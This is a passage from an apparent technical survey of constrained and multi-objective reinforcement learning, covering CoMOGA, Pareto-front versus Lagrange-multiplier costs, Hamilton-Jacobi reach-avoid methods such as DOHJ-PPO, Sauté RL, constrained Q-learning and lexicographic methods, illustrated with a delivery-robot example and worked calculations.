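The weighted-sum methods did badly on deep sea treasure, where most of the front is unsupported, and best on Minecart, whose designers gave it a convex front. The A2C version still came closest on Reacher, a robot-arm task with four objectives and a mostly convex front. So searching without fixed weights is somewhat less accurate when fixed weights would have worked, but much more accurate when they would not. The deep Q-learning version was weak on two of the three tasks, perhaps partly because it chooses actions using the rewards collected in the current run, while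 the score depends on their average over runs.

IPRO also needed more training data than Pareto Conditioned Networks on deep sea treasure, because it learns one policy at a time. If the tolerance divides each objective's range into ten steps, the proven limit on the number of searches is 19 for two objectives, 271 for three, 3,439 for four and over 600 million for nine.

C-MORL's running time, by contrast, grows only in proportion to the number of objectives when the number of policies and steps is fixed, but there is no guarantee of how closely those policies cover the front. On the nine-objective heating task, C-MORL finished while three of its baselines exceeded the 100-hour time limit. It found a better set of policies than the remaining baselines, but nobody knows how much of the true front is missing.

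### Multipliers that last for one update

CoMOGA, an algorithm by Kim and colleagues, solves a small constrained problem at every training step instead of a whole one for each policy. It handles several rewards and several safety limits together. They worry that when a network trains on a weighted sum of objectives, the one with the largest gradient can dominate the update and make another worse. Training may then get stuck at a poor policy.

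CoMOGA looks for the smallest change Δθ in the policy's parameters that improves every reward and keeps every cost within its limit:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \Delta\theta^{\top} H\, \Delta\theta \quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^{\top}\Delta\theta \ge \omega_i e_i, \qquad J_{c_k} + b_k^{\top}\Delta\theta \le d_k$$

The vectors $g_i$ and $b_k$ are the gradients of reward i and cost k, and the matrix H defines how to measure the size of a change. $e_i$ is the largest improvement in reward i that a single step can bring, and the user's preference $\omega_i$ sets how much of that improvement to require. If the solution is too large, the algorithm shortens it. If the policy already breaks a limit, the algorithm ignores the rewards for that step and reduces the costs.

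Suppose a policy has two parameters, the reward gradient is (1, 0), the cost gradient is (1, 1), and the cost is exactly at its limit. A plain step of (1, 0) would raise both the reward and the cost by 1. If H is the identity matrix, the smallest step that raises the reward by the same amount without raising the cost is (1, −1).

Each CoMOGA update involves Lagrange multipliers, although Kim and colleagues describe the method as free of additional optimisation variables. The step (1, −1) equals twice the reward gradient minus the cost gradient, and the factors 2 and 1 are the Lagrange multipliers of the small problem. Kim and colleagues also use such multipliers to prove that the method converges when the states and actions fit in a table. CoMOGA calculates new multipliers for each update and then discards them, so they cannot build up over many rounds of excess cost as in the previous section.

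CoMOGA was tested with five runs per method on two legged robots, which had to follow speed commands and save energy under three limits on balance, body height and foot contact. It was also tested on four navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium. CoMOGA met every limit and had the highest hypervolume on all six tasks. LP3 and PD-MORL, which had been extended with a Lagrange multiplier, each broke a limit on at least one navigation task. CoMOGA also had the highest hypervolume on three of six robot tasks without limits.

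Kim and colleagues tested the multiplier's role more directly in an ablation on two legged robots. When they handled the cost limits with an ordinary learned multiplier and kept the rest of the method, the costs became unstable. When they instead kept their handling of the limits but combined the rewards in a weighted sum, the costs stayed within their limits but the hypervolume fell. This supports their view that the learned multiplier causes the instability, at least on these two robots.

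Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the policies CoMOGA learns may cover only a narrow part of the Pareto front. Moving from one Pareto-optimal policy to another always makes some objective worse, and CoMOGA avoids updates that do so while the limits are met.

### The cost of a front and the cost of a multiplier

An operator with one known budget needs only one policy, and a method that learns the multiplier can find it in a single training run if the run is stable. Setting the multiplier by hand takes several runs. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) note that the success of Lagrangian methods depends crucially on the choice of multiplier. An operator who knows only that the multiplier k lies between 0 and 8 could train at k = 4, check whether the cost is too high, and halve the interval each time. Six runs would narrow the interval to a width of 1/8. For the robot, the operator would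 then know that k is close to 1, but each run would still have returned either Fast or Slow.

The experiments with C-MORL give a rough estimate of how much training a front takes. On the two-objective Hopper, Liu and colleagues spent 1 million training steps on six initial policies and another half a million on filling the gaps. The whole front therefore took as many steps as nine of the initial policies, or three more than the six trials above. This comparison makes the front look slightly better than it should, because those policies were not fully trained. Doubling all the training raised the hypervolume from 1.39 to 1.45.

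With two objectives, learning a Pareto front can be worthwhile even for a few possible budgets, since a new budget only requires looking up a policy on the front. But with eight limits, a primal-dual method updates eight multipliers in the same run, while a front with eight costs and one reward has nine objectives and may be infeasible to cover to a guaranteed accuracy. An operator who has many fixed limits and doesn't want to compare alternatives will usually do better with multipliers.

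## Goal-reaching and hazard-avoidance as hard constraints

Almost all the methods so far add up rewards and costs over a run. Sums fit poorly with requirements such as reaching a door and never hitting anyone, because a single collision makes the run a failure however well the rest goes. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory, instead scores a run by its best and worst moments. It is named after the differential equations that these scores satisfy in continuous time. Engineers traditionally solve these equations on a grid of states.

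The designer supplies two functions of the state. The goal score r is positive inside the goal, and the safety margin q is positive outside the hazard and zero or negative inside it. For the delivery robot, q could be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and r could be 1 minus the distance to the door, both in metres. (One sentence in the paper by Sharpless and colleagues reverses the sign of q, but the Bellman equations in the paper use this convention.)

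Suppose the robot can make one of three runs, each with three steps:

| Run | Goal score r | Safety margin q | Best r | Worst q | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2, 1, −1 | 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | −2, 4, 4 | 3, −1, 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Idle | −2, −2, −2 | 3, 3, 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

Run A reaches the goal at its second step and never enters the hazard. Run B gets further inside the goal but passes through the hazard. Idle stays where it starts. The last column is positive only if the run meets both requirements, so B's high goal score cannot make up for passing through the hazard.

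### Why sums can pick the wrong run

If we sum r + kq over each run, A scores −2 + 6k, B scores 6 + 5k and Idle scores −6 + 9k. A beats B only if k is above 8, and it beats Idle only if k is below 4/3. No k meets both conditions, so A is unsupported, like the robot's Middle route.

A random mixture that takes B half the time and Idle the other half has average totals of 0 for r and 7 for q, which dominate A's totals of −2 and 6. Yet every run fails, because the robot either hits the hazard or never reaches the goal.

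Part of the trouble is that Idle is rewarded at every step for being far from the hazard. If we instead subtract a penalty p for each step inside the hazard, the scores are −2 for A, 6 − p for B and −6 for Idle, so A scores highest whenever p is above 8. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves more generally that any large enough penalty makes the optimal controllers safe, and that they still earn as much as any safe controller can. A sum can therefore enforce safety without an exactly tuned penalty. But the designer may not know how large the penalty must be, and very large penalties can destabilise learning, as the section on multipliers showed.

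The penalty also does not ensure that the robot reaches the goal. A robot that waits just outside the door, with r = −0.5 at every step, would score −1.5 and beat A without ever arriving. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues make the same objection in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Using a point moving in a plane, they compared a sum of discounted costs with a score for reaching the goal safely. They attribute the sum's failures to its being only a proxy for the property they wanted, and they expect the reach-avoid score to generalize better to new environments.

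### Learning the best and worst moments

Reachability theory assigns a value to each of the basic tasks:

$$V_R^{\pi} = \max_t r(s_t), \qquad V_A^{\pi} = \min_t q(s_t), \qquad V_{RA}^{\pi} = \max_t \min\left\{r(s_t),\; \min_{\tau\le t} q(s_\tau)\right\}$$

The reach value $V_R$ is positive if the agent ever enters the goal, and the avoid value $V_A$ is positive if it never enters the hazard. The reach-avoid value $V_{RA}$ is positive if the agent enters the goal without having touched the hazard up to that moment. As the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, the sign alone shows whether a policy achieves the task from a given state. An ordinary return of, say, 37 does not show this.

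The best reach-avoid value satisfies a Bellman equation, with f(s, a) for the state that follows s after action a:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\max\left\{\max_a V(f(s,a)),\; r(s)\right\},\; q(s)\right\}$$

The inner part takes the higher of the current goal score and the best result still to come. The outer minimum then limits the value to the current safety margin. In run A, calculated backwards, the last state is worth min(−1, 1) = −1. The middle state is worth 1, because its goal score of 1 is higher than the value that follows and below its margin of 2. The first state is also worth 1. In run B, the values from last to first are 3, −1 and −1. The last state has a goal score of 4, but its margin limits its value to 3. The collision in the middle state limits the values of that state and the first state to −1.

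An agent cannot safely learn from this equation as it stands, because it can have many solutions. Suppose the robot is stuck in a state with r = −2 and q = 3. The true value is −2, but any number from −2 to 3 satisfies the equation, so a mistaken estimate of 2 would never change. Hsu and colleagues solve this with a discounted version:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\min\{r(s), q(s)\} + \gamma\min\left\{\max\left\{\max_a V(f(s,a)),\; r(s)\right\},\; q(s)\right\}$$

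With γ = 0.9, the mistaken estimate becomes 1.6 after one update and keeps falling towards −2. Each update now shrinks errors by a factor of γ, as in ordinary Q-learning, and the solution approaches the true reach-avoid value as γ approaches 1. The update also works with a deep Q-network. Hsu and colleagues tested it on the moving point, a simple car, a lunar lander and a game between an attacker and a defender.

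### Staying safe after reaching the goal

The reach-avoid value ignores everything after the agent reaches the goal. Suppose run A ended with a margin of −2 instead of 1. Its reach-avoid value would still be 1, although the robot reaches the door and then crashes. Sharpless and colleagues therefore study a stricter task, reach-always-avoid, with the value from the last column of the table:

$$V_{RAA}^{\pi} = \min\left\{\max_t r(s_t),\; \min_t q(s_t)\right\}$$

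For the run that ends in a crash, this is min(1, −2) = −2.

They prove that the agent can solve this task in two stages. It first learns $V_A^*(s)$, the best worst-case margin it can maintain from each state onwards. It then solves an ordinary reach-avoid problem with a modified goal score:

$$\tilde{r}(s) = \min\left\{r(s),\; V_A^*(s)\right\}$$

Suppose the robot can deliver to a front door with r = 4 or a back door with r = 1. The front door is at the top of a slope, and a robot that stops there always rolls into traffic, so $V_A^*$ is −2 there and 1 at the back door. The modified scores are −2 for the front door and 1 for the back door, so the robot goes to the back door. It doesn't have to weigh goal scores against the risk of traffic, because arriving counts only to the extent that the robot can stay safe afterwards.

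### Reaching two goals

The other new task, reach-reach, requires the agent to reach two goals in either order. Its value is the smaller of the two best goal scores, and the decomposition needs three reach problems. The agent learns the best reach value for each goal separately, $V_{R1}^*$ and $V_{R2}^*$, and then solves a third reach problem with the score

$$\tilde{r}(s) = \max\left\{\min\{r_1(s), V_{R2}^*(s)\},\; \min\{r_2(s), V_{R1}^*(s)\}\right\}$$

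This score is high in states where the agent is at one goal and can still get to the other.

Taking the smaller of $V_{R1}^*$ and $V_{R2}^*$ at the start can give the wrong value for reaching both goals. Sharpless and colleagues give a counterexample in which a boat must deliver supplies to two islands side by side in a strong current. From upstream the boat can reach either island, but it cannot cross from one to the other. If both separate values are 1, their minimum is also 1, even though the boat cannot reach both islands. The modified score $\tilde{r}$ avoids this error. If the best score a boat at the west island can get for the east island is −2, then $\tilde{r}$ at the west island is −2.

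The same error can occur when an agent could either reach a goal or avoid a hazard, but cannot do both. This is why the decompositions needed a proof. In temporal logic, a formal language for tasks that unfold over time, "reach both islands" splits into two simpler statements about a given run, but the best achievable values do not split the same way, because the best run for one statement may rule out the other.

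### What the agent must remember

The best action can depend on what has already happened, so knowing the values is not enough to act well. If two goals lie on either side of a junction, a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state always turns the same way and reaches only one. In another example from Sharpless and colleagues, a robot avoids driving over a traffic cone unless it has to in order to reach its target. Whether it should drive over the cone depends on whether it has already reached the target.

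The solution is to add two numbers to the state. For reach-always-avoid, these are the best goal score and the worst safety margin so far. For reach-reach, they are the best score so far for each goal. Sharpless and colleagues prove that a deterministic policy with this memory does as well as the best possible sequence of actions, so remembering more would not help. Pareto Q-learning also needs memory when it follows a chosen vector, but its agent tracks the sum of rewards it still has to collect.

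The proof constructs the policy by switching between simpler ones. In reach-always-avoid, the agent follows the reach-avoid policy until the next step would reduce the smallest of three numbers: its best goal score, its worst margin, and the margin it can still guarantee. It then switches to the policy that only avoids the hazard. In reach-reach, the agent first heads for whichever goal is preferable in the combined problem, then switches to the policy for the other goal.

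### Training with DOHJ-PPO

Sharpless and colleagues turned these results into DOHJ-PPO, an algorithm for continuous actions. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how much each update can change the policy. Reach-always-avoid needs two actor-critic pairs, one for avoiding the hazard and one for the whole task, and reach-reach needs three.

All pairs learn at the same time. At each iteration the agent collects runs with the main policy, uses the current critics of the simpler problems to calculate $\tilde{r}$ along those runs, and updates the main policy with the reachability version of the Bellman update. It then trains the simpler policies from states that the main policy visited.

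Without these shared starting states, DOHJ-PPO did no better than a standard constrained method. An avoidance policy that trains on its own may stay in a safe area far from the goal, leaving its critic poorly trained to estimate safety near the goal, where the main policy needs that estimate.

### Results in simulation

Sharpless and colleagues illustrate the difference between the tasks using deep Q-learning in a small grid world. The agent drifts upwards and can only steer left, steer right or go straight, and a hazard slightly wider than the goal lies just beyond it. Agents trained on the reach-avoid value reached the goal, but some ended up where they could no longer avoid a collision. Agents trained on reach-always-avoid entered the goal at points where they could still avoid the hazard. With two goals and no hazard, the reach-reach agent visited both, while an agent trained on the plain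 reach value visited only one. The paper presents these results as pictures of trajectories, without success rates.

The main experiments used four simulated environments, with both tasks in each:

| Environment | Reach-always-avoid | Reach-reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | Pass under a ceiling and bring the head to a target without falling or hitting a wall | Bring the head to one target in front and another behind |
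| F16 (fighter jet) | Fly through a target zone, then turn before the wall behind it | Reach a high target and a low one |
| SafetyGym (moving point) | Reach the centre of a box among eight obstacles | Visit two opposite corners |
| HalfCheetah (running robot) | Jump an obstacle, reach the target and avoid a second obstacle just beyond | Run to a target on each side |

The ten baselines included four constrained methods that use multipliers, penalties or barriers, and three earlier reachability methods. The other three were a multi-objective version of PPO and two methods based on temporal logic. Sharpless and colleagues evaluated each trained agent on 1,000 runs from new starting positions.

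DOHJ-PPO came first or second in success rate on all eight tasks, with its largest lead on HalfCheetah, the hardest environment. It also generally needed the fewest steps to succeed. Most baselines often reached the goal or stayed safe, but few did both as the environments became harder. No other method did well on both kinds of task.

The strength of this evidence depends on the baselines, most of which were designed for other objectives. For reach-reach, Sharpless and colleagues tried three versions of constrained PPO. The first used the smaller of the two best scores as both objective and constraint, and the second used their sum as the objective but kept the minimum as the constraint. Their June 2025 preprint, which covered only Hopper and F16, reports that neither version completed a run successfully. The third version used the sum for both and did much better, but its constraint is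 too weak for the task. Best scores of 3 and −2 satisfy it even though the agent never reaches the second goal.

The constrained baseline also used the same three multiplier settings for Hopper, F16 and SafetyGym, and only one of them changed for HalfCheetah. The paper reports no search for better settings, so the comparison is stronger evidence of how these methods perform with little tuning than of how well they can perform. The paper does not explain how its single multi-objective baseline combined the objectives. That baseline's result is therefore weak evidence about multi-objective learning in general, and the comparison included no method that learns a whole Pareto front.

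### Settings that remain

The method needs no multiplier, as claimed, to decide whether a run succeeds, because multiplying q by any positive number changes the size of the value but not its sign. If some policy can complete the task, solving the problem exactly will produce one that does, whatever the units of r and q.

When no policy can both reach the goal and avoid the hazard, the units of the two scores affect which failure the method selects. In the F16 task with a wall, the goal score is 50 minus one fifth of the jet's distance from the target plane (the appendix prints it with the opposite sign), so it is positive within 250 units of the plane. The paper describes the safety margin as a plain distance. Suppose that from some starting position the jet can either turn back 350 units from the plane, which scores −20, or fly 30 units past the wall, which scores −30. The method selects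 turning back. If the goal score were instead 250 minus the distance, turning back would score −100 and the method would select hitting the wall.

The relative scale of r and q therefore determines how different failures compare. It can also affect learning when the task is possible, because early in training the agent may have found only policies that fail. Among successful policies, the scale determines which has the highest value. A policy with a best goal score of 1 and a worst margin of 4 has a lower value than one with 3 and 2, but a higher value if we multiply r by 10. This matters less because both policies complete the task.

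A designer also has to choose the thresholds that define arrival and collision, such as the 250 units for the jet. An engineer can often justify these thresholds by measurement, but a penalty per unit of hazard is harder to justify that way. The thresholds are more like the budget in a constrained problem than its multiplier.

The discount factor is harder to set because it pulls the value towards what is true now, which has opposite effects on reaching and avoiding. For run A, the discounted value at the start is 3γ − 2, which is negative if γ is below 2/3, even though the run succeeds. If the goal is n steps away and r stays at −2 until then, the value is $3\gamma^n - 2$. With γ = 0.999, it turns negative when the goal is more than 405 steps away. The agent may still head for the goal, because it compares values between actions, but the sign no longer indicates whether it will get there.

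Discounting makes the agent overestimate how safe a state is. If the margin is 3 now but an unavoidable crash with a margin of −1 lies n steps ahead, the discounted avoid value is $3 - 4\gamma^n$. With γ = 0.999, the agent treats the state as safe when the crash is 288 or more steps away. This error enters the modified score $\tilde{r}$, so a goal that leads to a distant crash can look acceptable. Sharpless and colleagues raise γ from 0.995 to 0.999 during training for Hopper and F16, and to 0.9995 for the other two environments. This lets the agent detect crashes further ahead, but it can still miss more distant ones.

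*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (July 2026) proposes a different discounted update that does not move the boundary between success and failure. Its experiments cover a point mass reaching a target and a simple car avoiding an obstacle. If the result holds on larger problems, the discount factor would affect how fast the agent learns but not which states it classifies as safe.

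Ordinary training settings also differ a little between environments. The learning rate for F16 is about three times that of the others, and two environments use half the exploration bonus of the other two. This fits the more modest claim that DOHJ-PPO needs "little to no tuning". On their project page, *Dual-Objective RL with Novel HJB Forms*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) say it needs so little tuning because it uses maxima and minima, whereas other methods must balance a sum.

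### Reaching the goal at the lowest cost

Reachability values do not account for energy, time or money. Among successful runs, they rank the one with the largest margins highest. *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Ge and Fan, 2024) introduces RC-PPO, which minimises the total cost of a run under the constraints that the agent reaches the goal and avoids unsafe states.

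The usual alternative to hard constraints is a weighted sum of all these aims, which can give poor results. If the robot receives a reward of 10 for reaching its goal and a penalty for the energy it uses, it will stay where it is whenever the trip's penalty is 12. A larger reward would make it move, but the designer would again have to decide how much weight to give reaching the goal relative to saving energy.

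A reachability problem can include a total cost if the state contains the remaining budget. Each step uses up some of the budget, and running out counts as a failure. If the minimum total cost of a safe trip is 12, the reach-avoid value is positive for a starting budget of 13 and negative for 11. A search over budgets can therefore find the minimum cost without a penalty for failure. The agent has to learn values for a range of budgets, which makes the problem larger.

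In results reported by So, Ge and Fan, RC-PPO reached its goals about as often as other methods, with cumulative costs up to 57 per cent lower. That is the largest reduction they found, so the typical reduction may be much smaller. RC-PPO was also one of the ten baselines for DOHJ-PPO, on tasks that RC-PPO was not designed for.

### Random dynamics and adversaries

The decomposition theorems assume that each action has only one possible outcome. When outcomes are random, the sign of a policy's average value no longer indicates whether the policy succeeds. For example, a policy that ends with a value of 10 or −1, each with probability one half, has an average of 4.5 but fails half the time. Another policy, which ends with a value of 1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, has a negative average even though it usually succeeds.

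DOHJ-PPO averages at each step because its policy chooses actions at random during training. Sharpless and colleagues prove that this is harmless for the discounted reach-avoid problem when the policy is the only source of randomness. No random policy has a higher averaged value than the best deterministic policy, and some policy attains that value. Their guarantee does not cover random environments, because an average of minima generally differs from the minimum of averages.

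DOHJ-PPO was tested with three levels of noise added to the speeds and rotation of HalfCheetah, and compared with the three best baselines on each task. On reach-always-avoid, its peak success rate was 8 to 22 per cent above that of the next best method, except at the highest noise level, where all methods did equally badly. On reach-reach, its lead was above 30 per cent in every setting except moderate noise, where it was above 15 per cent. One temporal-logic baseline reached its peak sooner, but in three of the four settings that peak was only half as high as DOHJ-PPO's.

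These figures come from the best of three training runs for each method, so they show what each method can achieve but are weak evidence of how reliably it does so. The noise was also Gaussian, so very large disturbances are rare but possible. No policy can therefore strictly guarantee safety on every run, and the operator has to accept some probability of failure.

A sum of rewards does work if the aim is to maximise the probability of success. The run ends when the agent enters the goal or the hazard, and the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the expected return is the probability of reaching the goal before the hazard. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (August 2026) proves an exact equivalence of this kind for tasks with a time limit. It also notes that earlier Bellman equations for this probability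 multiply terms together, so standard learning algorithms cannot use them directly. In practice, the simple reward gives the agent no information until it first reaches the goal, whereas r and q measure how close it is at every step.

A designer who wants a guarantee can treat disturbances as the moves of an opponent of limited strength. A positive value then means that the agent succeeds whatever the opponent does. *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions* (July 2026) extends the decompositions to this setting and applies them to drug dosing, where a dose has to achieve its effect without causing harm. *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (August 2026) continues the work on games. The guarantee covers only disturbances within the assumed limit, which the designer again has to choose. A higher limit protects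 against stronger disturbances but can leave the agent with no policy that succeeds.

### Longer tasks

Many tasks have more than two requirements. For example, a robot may have to collect a parcel, deliver it, return to its charger and keep clear of people throughout. Sharpless and colleagues describe their two theorems as base cases of a broader algebra for tasks written in temporal logic. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (August 2026) also enlarges the set of basic tasks. For a longer task, the agent learns a graph of values, in which the value of one stage is part of the goal score for the stage before it.

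The difficulty is knowing when to move from one stage to the next. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (May 2026) addresses this by making the value and the Q-function depend on the history of states, which yields an optimal policy for a broad class of tasks. The same values can also be used to filter another controller's actions, overriding any that would make the task impossible to complete. The paper demonstrates this on a small Crazyflie drone, comparing an unsafe policy with no filter, with a filter for safety alone, and with a filter for the whole task.

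## When a hazard should be a limit and when a trade-off

If a hazard is treated as a limit, no delivery reward can justify exceeding that limit, and any hazard below it is ignored. If it is treated as a trade-off, every unit of hazard counts, but enough reward can justify any amount. Neither approach suits every hazard. A trade-off could let the robot hit a pedestrian because the parcel was valuable, and a limit could stop deliveries because the tyres had worn slightly more than planned.

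### A limit on every run

Suppose the operator permits a hazard cost of at most 5 on every trip, and a given route's cost never varies. The mixture of Fast and Slow that was optimal for an average limit of 5 exceeds the per-trip limit on 5/8 of trips. Only Middle and Slow stay within it, and Middle earns more reward. Middle is therefore the best policy, but no choice of weights selects it, so the robot needs some other way of ruling out Fast.

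Constrained Q-learning removes unsafe actions from the Q-learning update itself. Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, assume that a designer can test each action in each state against every limit. With $S_C(s')$ for the actions that pass in the next state, the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a' \in S_C(s')} Q(s',a')\right)$$

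Training with ordinary Q-learning and blocking unsafe actions only when the agent acts would be simpler, but it can produce a poor policy. In an example from the paper, one road leads safely to a return of 2. Another road forks into an unsafe path worth 3 and a safe one worth 1. Ordinary Q-learning values the forked road at 3, so the agent takes it, finds the unsafe path blocked, and gets 1. Constrained Q-learning values the forked road at 1, so the agent takes the other road and gets 2.

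Kalweit and colleagues extended this example with up to ten unsafe branches. As a baseline, they used Q-learning with a reward of minus infinity for entering an unsafe state. Constrained Q-learning needed 25 per cent fewer samples than the baseline with one branch and up to 90 per cent fewer with ten. Much of this advantage comes from the designer's test, because the baseline has to enter unsafe states to learn which states are unsafe.

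The larger experiment simulated a motorway. The agent could keep its lane or move left or right, and it received more reward the closer it drove to a desired speed. It had to avoid unsafe lane changes, keep right when there was enough room, and change lanes at most twice in ten seconds. The last rule depends on future actions, so a network predicted the number of lane changes over the next five steps. The rule is less strict than a hard constraint because the prediction is an average and may be wrong.

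Over ten training runs, only the constrained agent followed all the rules at every step, and it also drove fast. The agent with a safety check only when acting never left its first lane. Two other baselines put penalties in the reward or in the training loss. Even after a search over 50 settings for each, they either drove slowly or often broke the keep-right and comfort rules. Kalweit and colleagues call the loss penalties Lagrangian, but their weights stay fixed during training, so these results are not evidence against methods that learn the multiplier.

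They also trained an agent on about 20,000 steps from recordings of German motorways and tested it in the simulator. With 20 to 40 vehicles on the road, it matched the simulator-trained agent, but the gap was larger in heavier traffic.

### Keeping track of the remaining budget

Testing single actions is not enough when hazard adds up over a trip. Suppose the first stretch exposes the robot to 1 or 4 units of hazard, with equal probability. The robot then chooses between a shortcut, with a delivery reward of 6 and 3 units of hazard, and a detour, with a reward of 2 and no hazard. If the limit is 5 units and the robot observes only its location, it must always take the detour, because the shortcut might bring the total to 7. If it also observes how much hazard the limit still allows, it can take the shortcut when 4 units remain and the detour when 1 remains. This keeps every trip within the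 limit and raises the average reward from 2 to 4.

Sauté RL, by Sootla and colleagues, adds this information to the state. The remaining budget z starts at the limit d and changes after each step by

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - l_t}{\gamma_l}$$

where $l_t$ is the hazard cost of the step and $\gamma_l$ the discount factor for hazards. The division accounts for discounting. With a limit of 5, a first cost of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the robot has about 4.4 units left, because later costs count for less. Once z is negative, every further step has an infinite cost, so any policy with a finite expected cost keeps the limit with probability one.

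The method changes the environment and leaves the learning algorithm as it is. Sootla and colleagues combined it with five existing algorithms and report that it can outperform other methods when staying within the limit is especially important.

In practice, a large number n replaces the infinite cost of overspending the budget. The best achievable values provably approach those of the infinite-cost problem as n grows, but with a finite n the agent may still accept a small chance of overspending in exchange for more reward. For example, if an action gains 2 units of reward and overspends the budget in one run out of 1,000, the agent will take it unless the total penalty for overspending is above 2,000. The designer therefore still has to choose a penalty, but any sufficiently large one will do.

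Trade-offs that apply to single runs can require similar memory. Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out that this is true whichever kind of multi-objective algorithm trains the policy, with some exceptions, such as fully deterministic environments. Even in those environments, multi-objective Q-learning may need the running total to choose actions.

### Putting safety first

An operator may find it easier to rank the objectives than to set a limit or a weight. A lexicographic order compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. If hazards rank first, the robot takes Slow.

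Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought such orders into reinforcement learning in 1998. In a thresholded order, an objective stops counting once it reaches a set level. If that level is a hazard cost of 5, Middle and Slow tie on hazards, and Middle wins on delivery. For fixed routes, the result is the same as with a limit, as long as at least one route stays within the threshold.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, present two families of algorithms for learning a strict order, and only one of them uses Lagrange multipliers. The value-based family learns a separate Q-function for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose safety value is within a tolerance τ of the best, and then picks the one with the highest delivery value:

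$$a = \arg\max_{a' \in \Delta(s)} Q_2(s,a'), \qquad \Delta(s) = \left\{a : Q_1(s,a) \ge \max_{a'} Q_1(s,a') - \tau\right\}$$

The update for $Q_2$ uses the same restricted set in the next state. This is close to constrained Q-learning, except that the agent learns which actions are acceptable, so the designer does not have to supply a test.

The tolerance τ is necessary because learned values are noisy and exact ties are rare. The algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy if τ is smaller than the smallest gap between the Q-values of different actions, but that gap is unknown in advance. With any tolerance, the eventual loss on each of the first two objectives is at most τ/(1 − γ). For τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1 unit.

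A large tolerance works like a limit measured from the safest available option. With τ = 5, the robot keeps Middle and Slow and then chooses Middle. Such a tolerance can help an operator who wants the robot to be nearly as safe as possible but does not know how safe it can be.

The policy-based algorithms, LA2C and LPPO, adjust the policy directly. If the best safety score found so far is $k_1$, they solve

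$$\max_\theta\; K_2(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad K_1(\theta) \ge k_1 - \tau$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ measure safety and delivery for a policy with parameters θ. They do so with a learned Lagrange multiplier for each higher-ranked objective. The tolerance leaves some room inside the constraint, as Slater's condition requires.

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three constrained methods on tasks with one reward and one safety cost, using ten runs each. In a cart-and-pole task, their value-based algorithm earned the most reward among the safer agents. In a grid world with unsafe squares, it was the safest of all the agents but earned no reward. Their LA2C and LPPO algorithms were about as safe as two of the constrained methods in the same grid world and earned more reward than either.

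The main objection to strict orders is that they give up any gain to avoid the slightest risk, and the grid-world result may be an example. In that task, a tenth of the steps are random, so almost any trip near an unsafe square carries some risk. Similarly, a robot that ranks hazards first would choose Slow over a route with a delivery reward of 1,000 and a hazard cost of 0.01. In a random environment, where few actions are exactly equally safe, the second objective may rarely matter.

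A threshold avoids this problem but gives the agent no reason to be safer than the threshold requires. With a limit of 5, the agent prefers Middle to a route worth (4.9, −1), which earns only 0.1 less reward and avoids four fifths of the hazard. The operator could keep the limit and also subtract a small penalty for hazards within it. At 0.5 per unit, the safer route scores 4.4 and Middle 2.5, while Fast remains forbidden.

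A large enough weight on safety can approximate a strict order when there are finitely many policies to compare. For the robot's three routes, any k above 1 gives Slow. But the designer must know how large to make the weight, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that this approximation requires some prior knowledge of the best value attainable on each objective.

Nonlinear ways of ranking vectors can also mislead a value-based learner. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) calls one such problem value function interference. Suppose again that the operator scores each trip by the smaller of its delivery reward and its safety margin. Fast and Slow both score 2, so the agent may switch between them at random. The value it stores for the state before the choice then drifts towards their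 average, (6, 6), which scores 6, although no trip on either route scores more than 2. The agent may therefore pass up a trip on Middle, which really scores 5. The paper also discusses sensitivity to overestimated values. Near a threshold, even a small overestimate could make an unsafe action look acceptable.

### A budget that nobody can name beforehand

Setting a limit or a threshold requires a number. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that this number is often hard to provide, since an engineer can rarely tell in advance how much effort a robot's motors will need for a task. Weights are also hard to choose when objectives have different units, such as kilowatt-hours and newtons.

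Their algorithm, MO-MPO, instead asks how much influence each objective should have on the policy. Each round has two steps. For each objective k, the algorithm first finds improved action probabilities,

$$q_k(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{Q_k(s,a)}{\eta_k}\right)$$

where the engineer sets a limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far $q_k$ may move from the old policy, and the algorithm calculates the $\eta_k$ that keeps to it. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.) It then fits one new policy to all the $q_k$ together.

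Suppose the robot starts by choosing each route with probability 1/3, and both objectives have a limit of about 0.21. This gives η = 5 for both. Ignoring a further limit on the overall change, the first round gives:

| Route | Improved for delivery | Improved for hazards | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 64% | 13% | 38% |
| Middle | 23% | 23% | 23% |
| Slow | 13% | 64% | 38% |

If the operator measures hazards in units a hundred times smaller, all hazard values and the calculated η for hazards become a hundred times larger, so the probabilities stay the same. With a weighted sum, the same change would make hazards count a hundred times as much.

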